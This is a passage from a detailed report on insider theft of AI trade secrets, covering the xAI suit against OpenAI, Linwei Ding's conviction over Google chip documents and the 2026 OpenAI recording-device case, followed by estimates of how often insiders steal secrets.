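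Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as requests for secrets could make any employer liable for holding an interview. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also found that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claim again and could revive it only through a successful appeal.

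Neither ruling establishes that OpenAI received nothing. When a recruit passes off a former employer's method as his own idea, his new employer may benefit without being liable if it has no reason to suspect this. A plaintiff can therefore lose such a case even if its technology reached the rival.

xAI's difficulty was partly one of access. The evidence it needed, such as OpenAI's internal messages and code, was in OpenAI's hands, and a plaintiff usually has to state a plausible claim before it can demand such records. That seems hard on a firm with a genuine grievance. The alternative also has costs, though. If several departures and one case of copying were enough, any AI company that lost a few engineers to a competitor could demand to inspect the competitor's most sensitive work. I.e., the suit itself would become a way of learning a rival's secrets, and recruiters would avoid people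 whose former employers were quick to sue.

Even with access, xAI might have struggled to prove that its secrets were used. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Beck Reed Riden calls how to prove use one of the thorniest questions in AI cases and says the February dismissal left it unanswered. An expert can compare two circuit-board drawings side by side, but a training method leaves no such obvious mark on the finished model. Two laboratories can also arrive at similar methods independently.

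### Theft for the rival, or hoarding?

Engineers also copy files for reasons unrelated to a new employer. Some want a record of their work, or feel that they own what they made, like many in CERT's Entitled Independent group. Such hoarding can still lead to a civil suit, but a prosecutor has to show that the files were meant to benefit somebody else. This is difficult because a hoarder and a thief may copy the same files in the same week.

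The timing of the copying is weak evidence of motive. Levandowski was negotiating with Uber when he made the main download, and Li resigned three days after the alleged copying, which links the copying to the move. But a hoarder also has to copy files before the employer cuts off access, so either motive would lead to a burst of downloads just before a resignation.

Concealment has the same weakness as evidence. If Li did rename files and delete logs, he probably knew that he was breaking the rules, but a hoarder who knew the rules would also have reason to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of engineers who steal for a rival delete their logs, and that 60% of hoarders do. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before learning of the deletion should then raise the probability of theft for the rival only from 50% to 57% (80 ÷ 140).

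The choice of files can be more informative. An engineer might keep circuit-board schematics from his own team out of pride, as Levandowski may have done. Pride is a weaker explanation for keeping a document that set out every team's goals, from which a competitor could learn what Google was working on and how far it had got. As a team leader, he had an ordinary reason to read it, but less reason to want it on a personal laptop two weeks before leaving. If Li took the whole code base, he took far more than he could have written himself. But copying everything is easier than picking out one's own work, so a careless hoarder might also do it.

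xAI presents the stock sale as part of a plan in which Li cashed out, copied the files and resigned. The sale did leave him with less to lose if xAI fell behind. But an employee who means to leave a private company has good reason to sell shares while the company is willing to arrange it, and a person who has just received $7 million has less need to sell secrets. Levandowski had a more direct financial interest. He was negotiating the sale of his own start-up to Uber, and anything that sped up the start-up's LiDAR work could have made it more valuable.

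The most useful evidence would be about the rival, such as a message asking for the files, a copy on its servers or a matching design in its product. Waymo had some evidence of this kind, though Uber disputed it and no jury weighed it. xAI had evidence of a job offer and a recruiting presentation, which any honest candidate would also have. Levandowski's case is clearer mainly because he admitted his purpose, at least for one document. He faced 33 counts carrying up to ten years each, which gave him a strong incentive to accept a plea deal, but his admission fits the negotiations and the kind of document he took. It is reasonable to conclude that he stole for a rival and for himself, while Li's motive is unknown.

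Part of the difference comes from when each employer noticed the copying. Waymo got its clue a year after the download, when Levandowski was already working for Uber and there was a product to compare. xAI confronted Li before he was due to start at OpenAI, and the restraining order then kept him out of jobs where he could have used the files. If he had meant to use them at OpenAI, the early discovery may have prevented the harm but also left no evidence of his intention. As firms spot copying sooner, they will probably catch more people whose purpose nobody can establish.

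## Linwei Ding, convicted of taking Google's AI secrets for ventures in China

The case against Linwei Ding, unlike xAI's dispute with Li, went to trial, and the evidence included years of his private messages. Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The fullest accounts of what followed are the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecutors' allegations, and The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial.

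### Two start-ups and a job at Google

Ding was looking for work in China well before he took any files. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter there, who later put him in touch with six companies. According to The Wire China, one rejected him for having too little experience developing GPUs, the graphics chips that many companies use to train AI. Another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because Google's systems were so unusual. In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer.

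The two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account. In June Yuan offered him the job at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. By the end of July Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents, about half the eventual total. He kept uploading files periodically until 2 May 2023.

Ding spent five months of that period in China, from October 2022 to March 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, he and Yuan planned a computing system for training large AI models. They pitched it to investors, who turned them down, and Ding left Rongshu in late April. By 30 May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Zhisuan proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He did not tell Google about either company.

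Prosecutors said that Ding lied to MiraclePlus too, sending it a video of Google's technology as a demonstration of his own product and inventing a reference from a Google vice president he had never met. MiraclePlus admitted him, and on 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors at its event in Beijing. One of his slides read, "We developed Google's tens-of-thousands of cards compute platform". A card is a board that carries an AI chip.

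In December Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge back from abroad. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and on 26 December he resigned from Google.

### What he took

The U.S. Department of Justice sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, the machines built around it, and the software that runs them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and the other two cover a custom network card, which moves data quickly between machines, and its software. The documents also described how Google coordinates thousands of chips to work as a single supercomputer.

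The documents explained how to build the computers that train a model, and none of the categories includes model weights. Knowing how to build such computers is valuable because the largest models don't fit on a single chip. Engineers have to split the work across thousands, which can cut the training time from years to perhaps weeks. Google trains its own Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips to other AI companies. According to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, Google wanted some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

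The defence argued that the documents were worth less than Google claimed. Its expert witness, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate even parts of the system. He may well be right, since a start-up with the TPU documents would still need a manufacturer for the chips. But a competitor can save time by learning which designs worked for Google, even if it can't copy them.

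Reports of how much Ding took vary because they count different things. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the later indictment. By the trial, the figure was over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of those documents, with 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. The theft charges therefore covered about 17% of the pages, and the rest were confidential at most.

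### What Google's monitoring missed

Google logged transfers of data out of its network, and software and analysts searched its records for suspicious activity. It also had an alert for "impossible" locations, such as an employee's badge opening a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else. Prosecutors described these controls at length in the indictment, probably because they had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Yet Ding uploaded files for almost a year without anyone stopping him.

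At the trial, Google's security staff gave two reasons why Ding's copying was hard to detect. The software that tracks uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to The Wire China, so even if it flagged only one event in 10,000, investigators would have 600 alerts to check every day. Matt Linton, who worked on the investigation, also testified that the way Ding copied the documents removed contextual information that the software relied on.

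Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in Beijing, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's confidential information, and Fuller closed the case.

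Google's logs already contained evidence of the earlier uploads, but nobody seems to have searched that far back. Google relied on a signed assurance, as xAI says it did with Li. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, prosecutors said that Ding downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed the assurance.

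Ding had also asked an intern to scan his badge while he was away, and she did so on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google had designed its location alert to catch this kind of mismatch, but failed to flag it. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money in China, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered them back to the office. If many people do this, a badge scanned while its owner is elsewhere is weak evidence of anything more serious than absence from the office.

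### The tip about Beijing

Around 29 December, somebody outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but the information was easy to find because MiraclePlus had published a summary of the event that mentioned his work at Google. Google suspended his network access about an hour after the tip, then searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning, Ding went to the office and deleted thousands of files from his laptop. The FBI later recovered more than 1,000 files from his personal account.

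The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google found only the 66 files from December on its own. A routine check when Ding resigned might not have revealed more. The CERT researchers who studied departing employees suggested reviewing their last two months of activity, but Ding's main series of uploads had ended eight months before he left. He gave himself away by advertising his time at Google to investors. An engineer who pitched the same company privately, or used the files without mentioning Google, might have escaped notice.

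Google staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents then learned that he was due to fly to Beijing within two days, and searched his home on the morning of 6 January.

The authorities arrested Ding in Newark, California, in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 a grand jury expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign state.

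### The argument over motive

Prosecutors based their evidence of that intent mostly on Zhisuan's business plans. Ding had circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. He had met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company that he said was willing to invest 10 million yuan. His list of prospective customers included other state bodies, and an internal memo of 14 December 2023 discussed selling services to government agencies and universities. In his application to the talent programme, he wrote that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

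This evidence shows that Ding wanted business from the Chinese state, but it is weaker evidence that he was loyal to China. An applicant to a government programme has a reason to promise to help the country, and a start-up founder may quote national policy to persuade investors that there is a market. A Zhisuan employee once compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left America and became a national hero in China. Ding laughed it off and asked to drop the subject.

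The defence said Ding had copied the documents as personal notes, to remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. His lawyer Grant Fondo mocked the idea in closing arguments that Ding had spent months intending "to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

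The theft charges required an intent to benefit somebody other than Google, not proof that anyone benefited, so Ding could be convicted even if nobody used the files. The timing also fits the prosecution's account better than Ding's. He had taken notes since he joined Google, but he began uploading them in the month he spoke to Yuan and stopped within days of leaving Rongshu. If he had only wanted a record of his work, he had no obvious reason to stop then, since he stayed at Google for another eight months.

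An exchange from August 2022 supports both sides. Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal document library and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was after a person left the job. He therefore understood the difference between files and knowledge, which makes it hard to believe that he thought he could keep the files. But he may have meant to give Rongshu only what he remembered.

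The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

### The acquittal on the espionage counts

That distinction lasted less than seven months, until Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He ruled that no rational jury could have found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had dated the charged thefts from June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but nearly all their evidence about the Chinese government came from November and December 2023. During the thefts, Ding was mainly working with Rongshu, a private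 company.

Dongfan Chung's case shows why the order of events was important. Chung had corresponded with Chinese officials in the 1980s, so a judge could infer why he still had Boeing's documents in 2006. Ding, however, approached state bodies only after he had copied the files. Prosecutors might have had a stronger case if they had also charged him with possessing the files in December 2023, when he was applying to the talent programme, but they would still have had to persuade Chhabria that he wanted to help the government, not just make money from it.

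The best-supported motive is Ding's career. He told the FBI on the day of the search that he had taken the notes "only for my career". The jury never heard this because a judge excluded the interview, finding that agents had not read him his rights. A guilty person might also say this to avoid a worse accusation, but the statement fits the years of job hunting, the rejections and the two start-ups.

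### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Ding's lawyers had also asked for a new trial, claiming that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The claim related to the wider dispute over prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists and engineers. Chhabria rejected it in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. The defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the crime. The range depends partly on financial loss, so it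 probably reflects how little loss prosecutors could prove rather than the value of Google's designs.

Ding must also compensate Google for losses of about $189,000 and pay a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000.

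At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Twelve days earlier he had called it disorganised and feeble. He may have been describing different aspects of the theft, since Ding copied files persistently but seems to have had no clear plan for using them.

Ding and the Justice Department are both appealing, and the department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, saying MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

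MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times. Prosecutors said that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The FBI searched his home less than seven weeks later, so he may have signed the agreement but never received the money.

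## The recording devices found at OpenAI in 2026

In the most recent of the three AI cases, federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives held meetings. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. He is charged only with interception of oral communications, which covers secretly recording what people say or trying to do so.

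### The find and the arrest

According to the US Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (13 October 2026), Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan had no authority to take part in them.

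The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the device as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a memory card slot and a detachable camera. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. The board is an ordinary component that hobbyists can buy, so any sophistication came from how somebody had set it up. Prosecutors say Alfozan encrypted the memory card and altered the device so that no data would pass between it and the television.

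According to the complaint, Alfozan went into the conference room on 5 October and looked behind the television. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff that day opened a bag he had left in another room. They found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI dismissed him.

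Federal magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered on 19 October that Alfozan stay in jail. An indictment on 27 October charged him with interception, not trade secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes, though its headline presents his guilt as fact. The case then went to Judge Vince Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's trial. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defence asked for a speedy trial and Chhabria set it for 20 January 2027. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, and his lawyers now plan to ask for a later trial.

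### How OpenAI traced the device

OpenAI found the recorder by searching the room. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says this happened during a routine check. Software that looks for unusual downloads would not have detected the recorder, because a microphone behind a television doesn't download files.

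The room had no security camera when somebody installed the device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, which is weak evidence by itself because he worked for the company. The footage of him looking behind the television is stronger evidence, but it was recorded after the device was found, so it doesn't show who installed it.

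Investigators also had his queries to an internal tool, which Antena 3 identifies as OpenAI's Codex. Before 28 September, he allegedly asked it about building addresses, meeting-room capacities and calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. An engineer arranging a meeting might ask some of these questions, and there is no sign that they caused concern at the time.

Prompts to a chatbot connect the device to Alfozan's household more directly. They came from an account associated with his wife, which the complaint says shared several identifiers with his own. Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used the account to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that some of the prompts on 27 and 28 September referred to the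 MAC address, a unique hardware identifier used on networks, of the device that OpenAI later found. If the complaint is right, whoever wrote those prompts had the recorder, or at least knew its address, before OpenAI discovered it, but prosecutors would still have to prove who that was.

OpenAI says it used its own models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this led to a specific employee. It does not say in the statement what the models did. They may have searched logs for the device's address, which would be quick and useful. OpenAI sells these models and has presented the case as an example of how AI can help with security, so it has a commercial reason to credit them. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had the prompts on its own servers, an advantage few other employers would have.

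OpenAI seems to have handled its suspect differently from Google and xAI. Google questioned Ding and accepted his signed assurance, and xAI wrote to Li on the day it found the log entries. OpenAI kept Alfozan in his job until the arrest, nine days after the find, though it is unclear when it began to suspect him. The footage from 5 October and the second recorder both date from those days. Waiting was also risky, because he held a ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

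### How long the recording went on

OpenAI found the device about two days after somebody installed it, which is fast compared with the year Waymo took to get its clue about Levandowski. However, prosecutors now say that the recording had gone on for weeks. They said in a court filing of 23 November that Alfozan's personal computer held recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

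Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings and attributes them to the device behind the television. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates, because the device could have recorded for at most 72 hours between 28 and 30 September. Either it was put there earlier, or most of the recordings came from other devices. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say the former engineer's phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. They also cite notes suggesting that he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company. If these allegations are true, the routine check detected only a late stage of the recording.

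After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement predates the prosecutors' account of what was on his computer, and it doesn't cover conversations. A rival couldn't run a model from a recorded meeting, but could learn which experiments had failed, or what OpenAI planned to release and when. Prosecutors say that at least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Alfozan's phone allegedly also held a photograph of a document marked "confidential", which appears to set out terms for a partnership with another company.

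### The claim about trade secrets

In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, cited this admission in a motion for his client's release. Within about a week of their first statement, prosecutors accused the defence of presuming "without support, that the government's investigation is complete", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

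In their reply, filed on 23 November, prosecutors said that many of the recordings contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". They said that Alfozan had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some, and that he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. At the hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and "certainly" had evidence of trade secret material on Alfozan's computer.

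These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Investigators may have gone through the audio in the days between them, and having a secret on a computer is not the same as stealing it. To prove theft, prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan meant the secret to bring an economic benefit to himself or anyone else except OpenAI. Prosecutors also had a reason to present the recordings as forcefully as possible, since they wanted to keep him in jail. The figure of 540 covers everything on the device, and only dozens of the recordings captured meetings at OpenAI.

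Tse released Alfozan anyway, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." On the evidence he had seen, he did not think a charge of interception justified jailing Alfozan before trial, but he did not rule out a connection to a foreign state. Alfozan must put up $500,000 of the bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew, stay in northern California and avoid contact with OpenAI's employees, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

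### Saudi contacts, business interests and the defence's reply

Prosecutors have presented evidence that Alfozan had Saudi contacts, but they have not alleged in any charge that he worked for Saudi Arabia. They say he was often in touch on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on 5 October. This person told him that the kingdom was starting an AI initiative and urged him to join, writing, "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly agreed but said he would not leave until his stock had vested, meaning that it was his to keep. OpenAI paid him a salary of $385,000 and had given him a $2.2 million equity grant, which on this account delayed his departure but did not deter the alleged recording.

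The messages describe a job offer and appeal to patriotism. Recruiters at rival companies send AI engineers similar messages without that appeal. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* notes that prosecutors did not state in their filing whether the royal told the suspect to record anything.

His alleged questions about Saudi Arabia are more suggestive. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly looked for information, including internal messages, about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September. In August and September he was in contact with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. A Saudi official negotiating with OpenAI would benefit greatly from knowing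 what the company's executives said in private.

But Alfozan could also have wanted this information for himself. He had been a venture partner at Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm, since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. Prosecutors say he was pursuing business opportunities in Saudi Arabia and applying to a leadership programme there, as Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Knowing OpenAI's plans for the country would make someone more attractive as an investor in Saudi AI or a candidate for a senior job in it. This would resemble Ding's use of his Google background to attract investors, and Alfozan could have done it without instructions from a government.

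The defence denies both versions. Rizk says that Alfozan has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and gave investigators access to his phone. The lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known among people who connect Silicon Valley with Saudi Arabia, so he might well have known a minister without spying for him. The tinkerer explanation fits the hobbyist board, but it fits less well with dozens of sorted and transcribed recordings of other people's meetings, if prosecutors can prove that allegation. Someone might still make such recordings out of curiosity about his bosses' plans, which would be a serious breach of trust but not theft for a rival or a state.

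The two sides also disagree about Alfozan's travel. Prosecutors point to one-way tickets for him, his wife and their baby. The defence says that he was about to start parental leave, that his wife had to leave by 12 October because her work authorisation had ended, and that he had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. After his arrest, a Saudi naval officer, who turned out to be his wife's brother-in-law, booked a flight home for her and the child. The Saudi consulate offered to pay the whole bond, which Tse compared to "a complete blank check". All this is relevant to whether Alfozan might flee, but it reveals little about why anyone hid a recorder.

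### What a trial could settle

To convict Alfozan of interception, prosecutors don't have to prove that the recordings contained trade secrets or that he meant them for anyone, so his motive could remain uncertain even if a jury finds him guilty. The conviction would then count as a crime by an insider at an AI company, but not as trade secret theft or economic espionage. An acquittal could also rest on a narrow point, such as doubt that he was the person using his wife's chatbot account.

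Prosecutors could still add charges. If they allege economic espionage, they would face the judge who threw out those counts against Ding. Ding had approached Chinese state bodies only after he copied the files, whereas Alfozan's alleged contacts with Saudi officials overlapped with the recordings. The timing would be less of a problem for prosecutors, but they would still need evidence that he recorded the meetings to benefit the Saudi government.

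Chhabria has said he worries that the defence isn't getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are also contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. If the recordings contain OpenAI's secrets, the company will have to let lawyers, experts and perhaps a jury examine them.

Whatever the verdict, the recorder sat for about two days in a room where OpenAI's executives discussed confidential plans. Whoever planted it needed access to the office and a few minutes alone with a television, but didn't need permission to open any files.

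## How often insiders steal

The engineers accused of taking secrets from Google, xAI and OpenAI worked among thousands of colleagues who have not been accused. To measure how common such theft is, researchers have to account for how many people could have stolen and how long they had to do it. They usually divide the number of thieves by the number of person-years, where a person-year is one person employed or holding access for one year. If 5 of 1,000 engineers steal something over two years, the rate is 5 ÷ 2,000, or one thief per 400 person-years.

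Published figures are rarely given as rates. Most of the rates below combine a count from one source with a denominator from another, so their accuracy depends on how well the two match.

### Known spies per cleared person

The count of offenders most closely matches the population they came from in the case of spies who held security clearances. In Herbig's tables, 37 of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015 had a clearance at the time. The other 30 (29 without a clearance and one whose status is unknown) must be excluded from the calculation because a count of cleared people doesn't include them.

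The number of people with security clearances is uncertain. The first precise count, from October 2010, was 4,266,091, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy. A year earlier, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had estimated about 2.4 million, leaving out some intelligence staff. Older estimates are 4.2 million for 1983 and 3.2 million for 1993. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that the total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million in 2015.

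An average of 4 million cleared people over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015 gives 104 million person-years. The 37 known spies therefore amount to 0.36 per million person-years, or about one new known spy a year for every 2.8 million cleared people. With so few cases, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from roughly 0.25 to 0.5.

Many people with clearances have no access to secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* explains that the official totals count everyone whom investigators have found eligible, whether or not an agency has given them access. The *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, lists 4,030,625 eligible people, of whom 2,831,941 (70%) had access. If that share held throughout, the exposure falls to 73 million person-years and the rate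 rises to about one in 2 million.

The gap between eligibility and access has since widened. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that about 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026 but only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. The official chart, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, covers only the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), omits four of its intelligence agencies and includes people who have left their jobs. Dividing the number of recent spies by 5.5 million would understate how often cleared staff spy.

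The same calculation for the 1980s gives 1.3 per million person-years, nearly four times the later rate. Fifty of the 74 people who began spying in that decade held clearances, but the estimates of the cleared population are rougher. GAO's *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) puts it at 4.3 million in March 1985, while GAO's *Information and Personnel Security* gives 3.7 million for the end of that year and 3.2 million for the end of 1987. With an average of 3.8 million over the decade, the rate is 50 ÷ 38 million person-years. Some of the fall is probably real, since fewer young servicemen were trying to sell secrets to Moscow, but some recent spies may not have been discovered yet.

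These rates measure how many people start spying, not how many are spying at a given moment. Thirty-seven known spies started over 26 years, or about 1.4 a year. If each had spied for five years, about seven would have been active at any one time.

A wider definition raises the number only modestly. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) looked for everyone convicted of deliberately removing Defense Department material without permission, including those who only kept it. They found 83 people who were arrested after 19 November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Over 32 years and 4 million cleared people, that is 0.65 per million person-years. The denominator fits less well here because it includes cleared staff at other departments and leaves out any offenders who had no clearance.

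A far larger count comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about one a year for every 6.5 million US residents. But that rate is based on all residents, including children and others with no access to secrets. The count of spies is also broad. Arms-export violations make up about two-thirds of the offences against the government, and many of the 172 listed spies born in Mexico had mainly sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminal groups. The rate suited Nowrasteh's purpose of assessing immigration policy, but it is a poor measure of how often people with access to secrets betray them.

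### Prosecutions and lawsuits per technical worker

For theft from companies, the nearest equivalent to the population of people with security clearances is the technical workforce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly 10 million workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics occupations in 2021. This denominator is on the high side because many of those workers never handle a valuable secret, though it leaves out managers and salespeople who do.

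Prosecutors charged 276 people under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, or about 11 a year. For a technical workforce of 10 million, that is about 1.1 defendants per million workers per year. The workforce was smaller in the earlier years, so the true rate would be a little higher.

However, not every defendant was an insider. In 2012 an indictment charged the South Korean company Kolon Industries and five of its executives with conspiring to steal secrets about DuPont's Kevlar fibre, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That case alone adds six defendants to the count, none of them DuPont insiders. If only half of all defendants were insiders, the rate would be 0.55 per million.

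Nowrasteh's data offer a rough check on this figure. Firms were the victims in 16.3% of his 1,485 cases, or about 242, which is eight a year. Among 10 million technical workers, that is 0.8 cases per million a year. The two counts probably share many cases, so their agreement suggests that both include most of the public prosecutions, but not that either measures how often theft occurs.

The number of prosecutions has stayed fairly steady. Perkins Coie counted an average of 7.2 criminal trade-secret cases a year before the Obama administration and 8.6 a year during it. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, listed six prosecutions for ordinary trade-secret theft in fiscal 2026 by August. The technical workforce grew over those decades and copying became far easier, so prosecutors' time and priorities probably limit the number of cases more than the amount of theft does.

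Civil suits are much more common. Owners filed more than 1,500 trade-secret suits in federal courts in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*. Judging by the federal cases described earlier, about 55% of suits accuse an employee or someone an employee helped, and roughly half concern technology. That gives 1,500 × 0.55 × 0.50, or about 410 suits. Among 10 million technical workers, this is 41 suits per million person-years, or one a year for every 24,000 workers.

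Some of these accusations are surely wrong, but the figure also leaves out state suits and counts a suit against four departing engineers as one. These errors could easily double or halve the rate, but they could not bring it down to the rate of prosecutions, which is almost 40 times lower.

### Thefts that firms report in surveys

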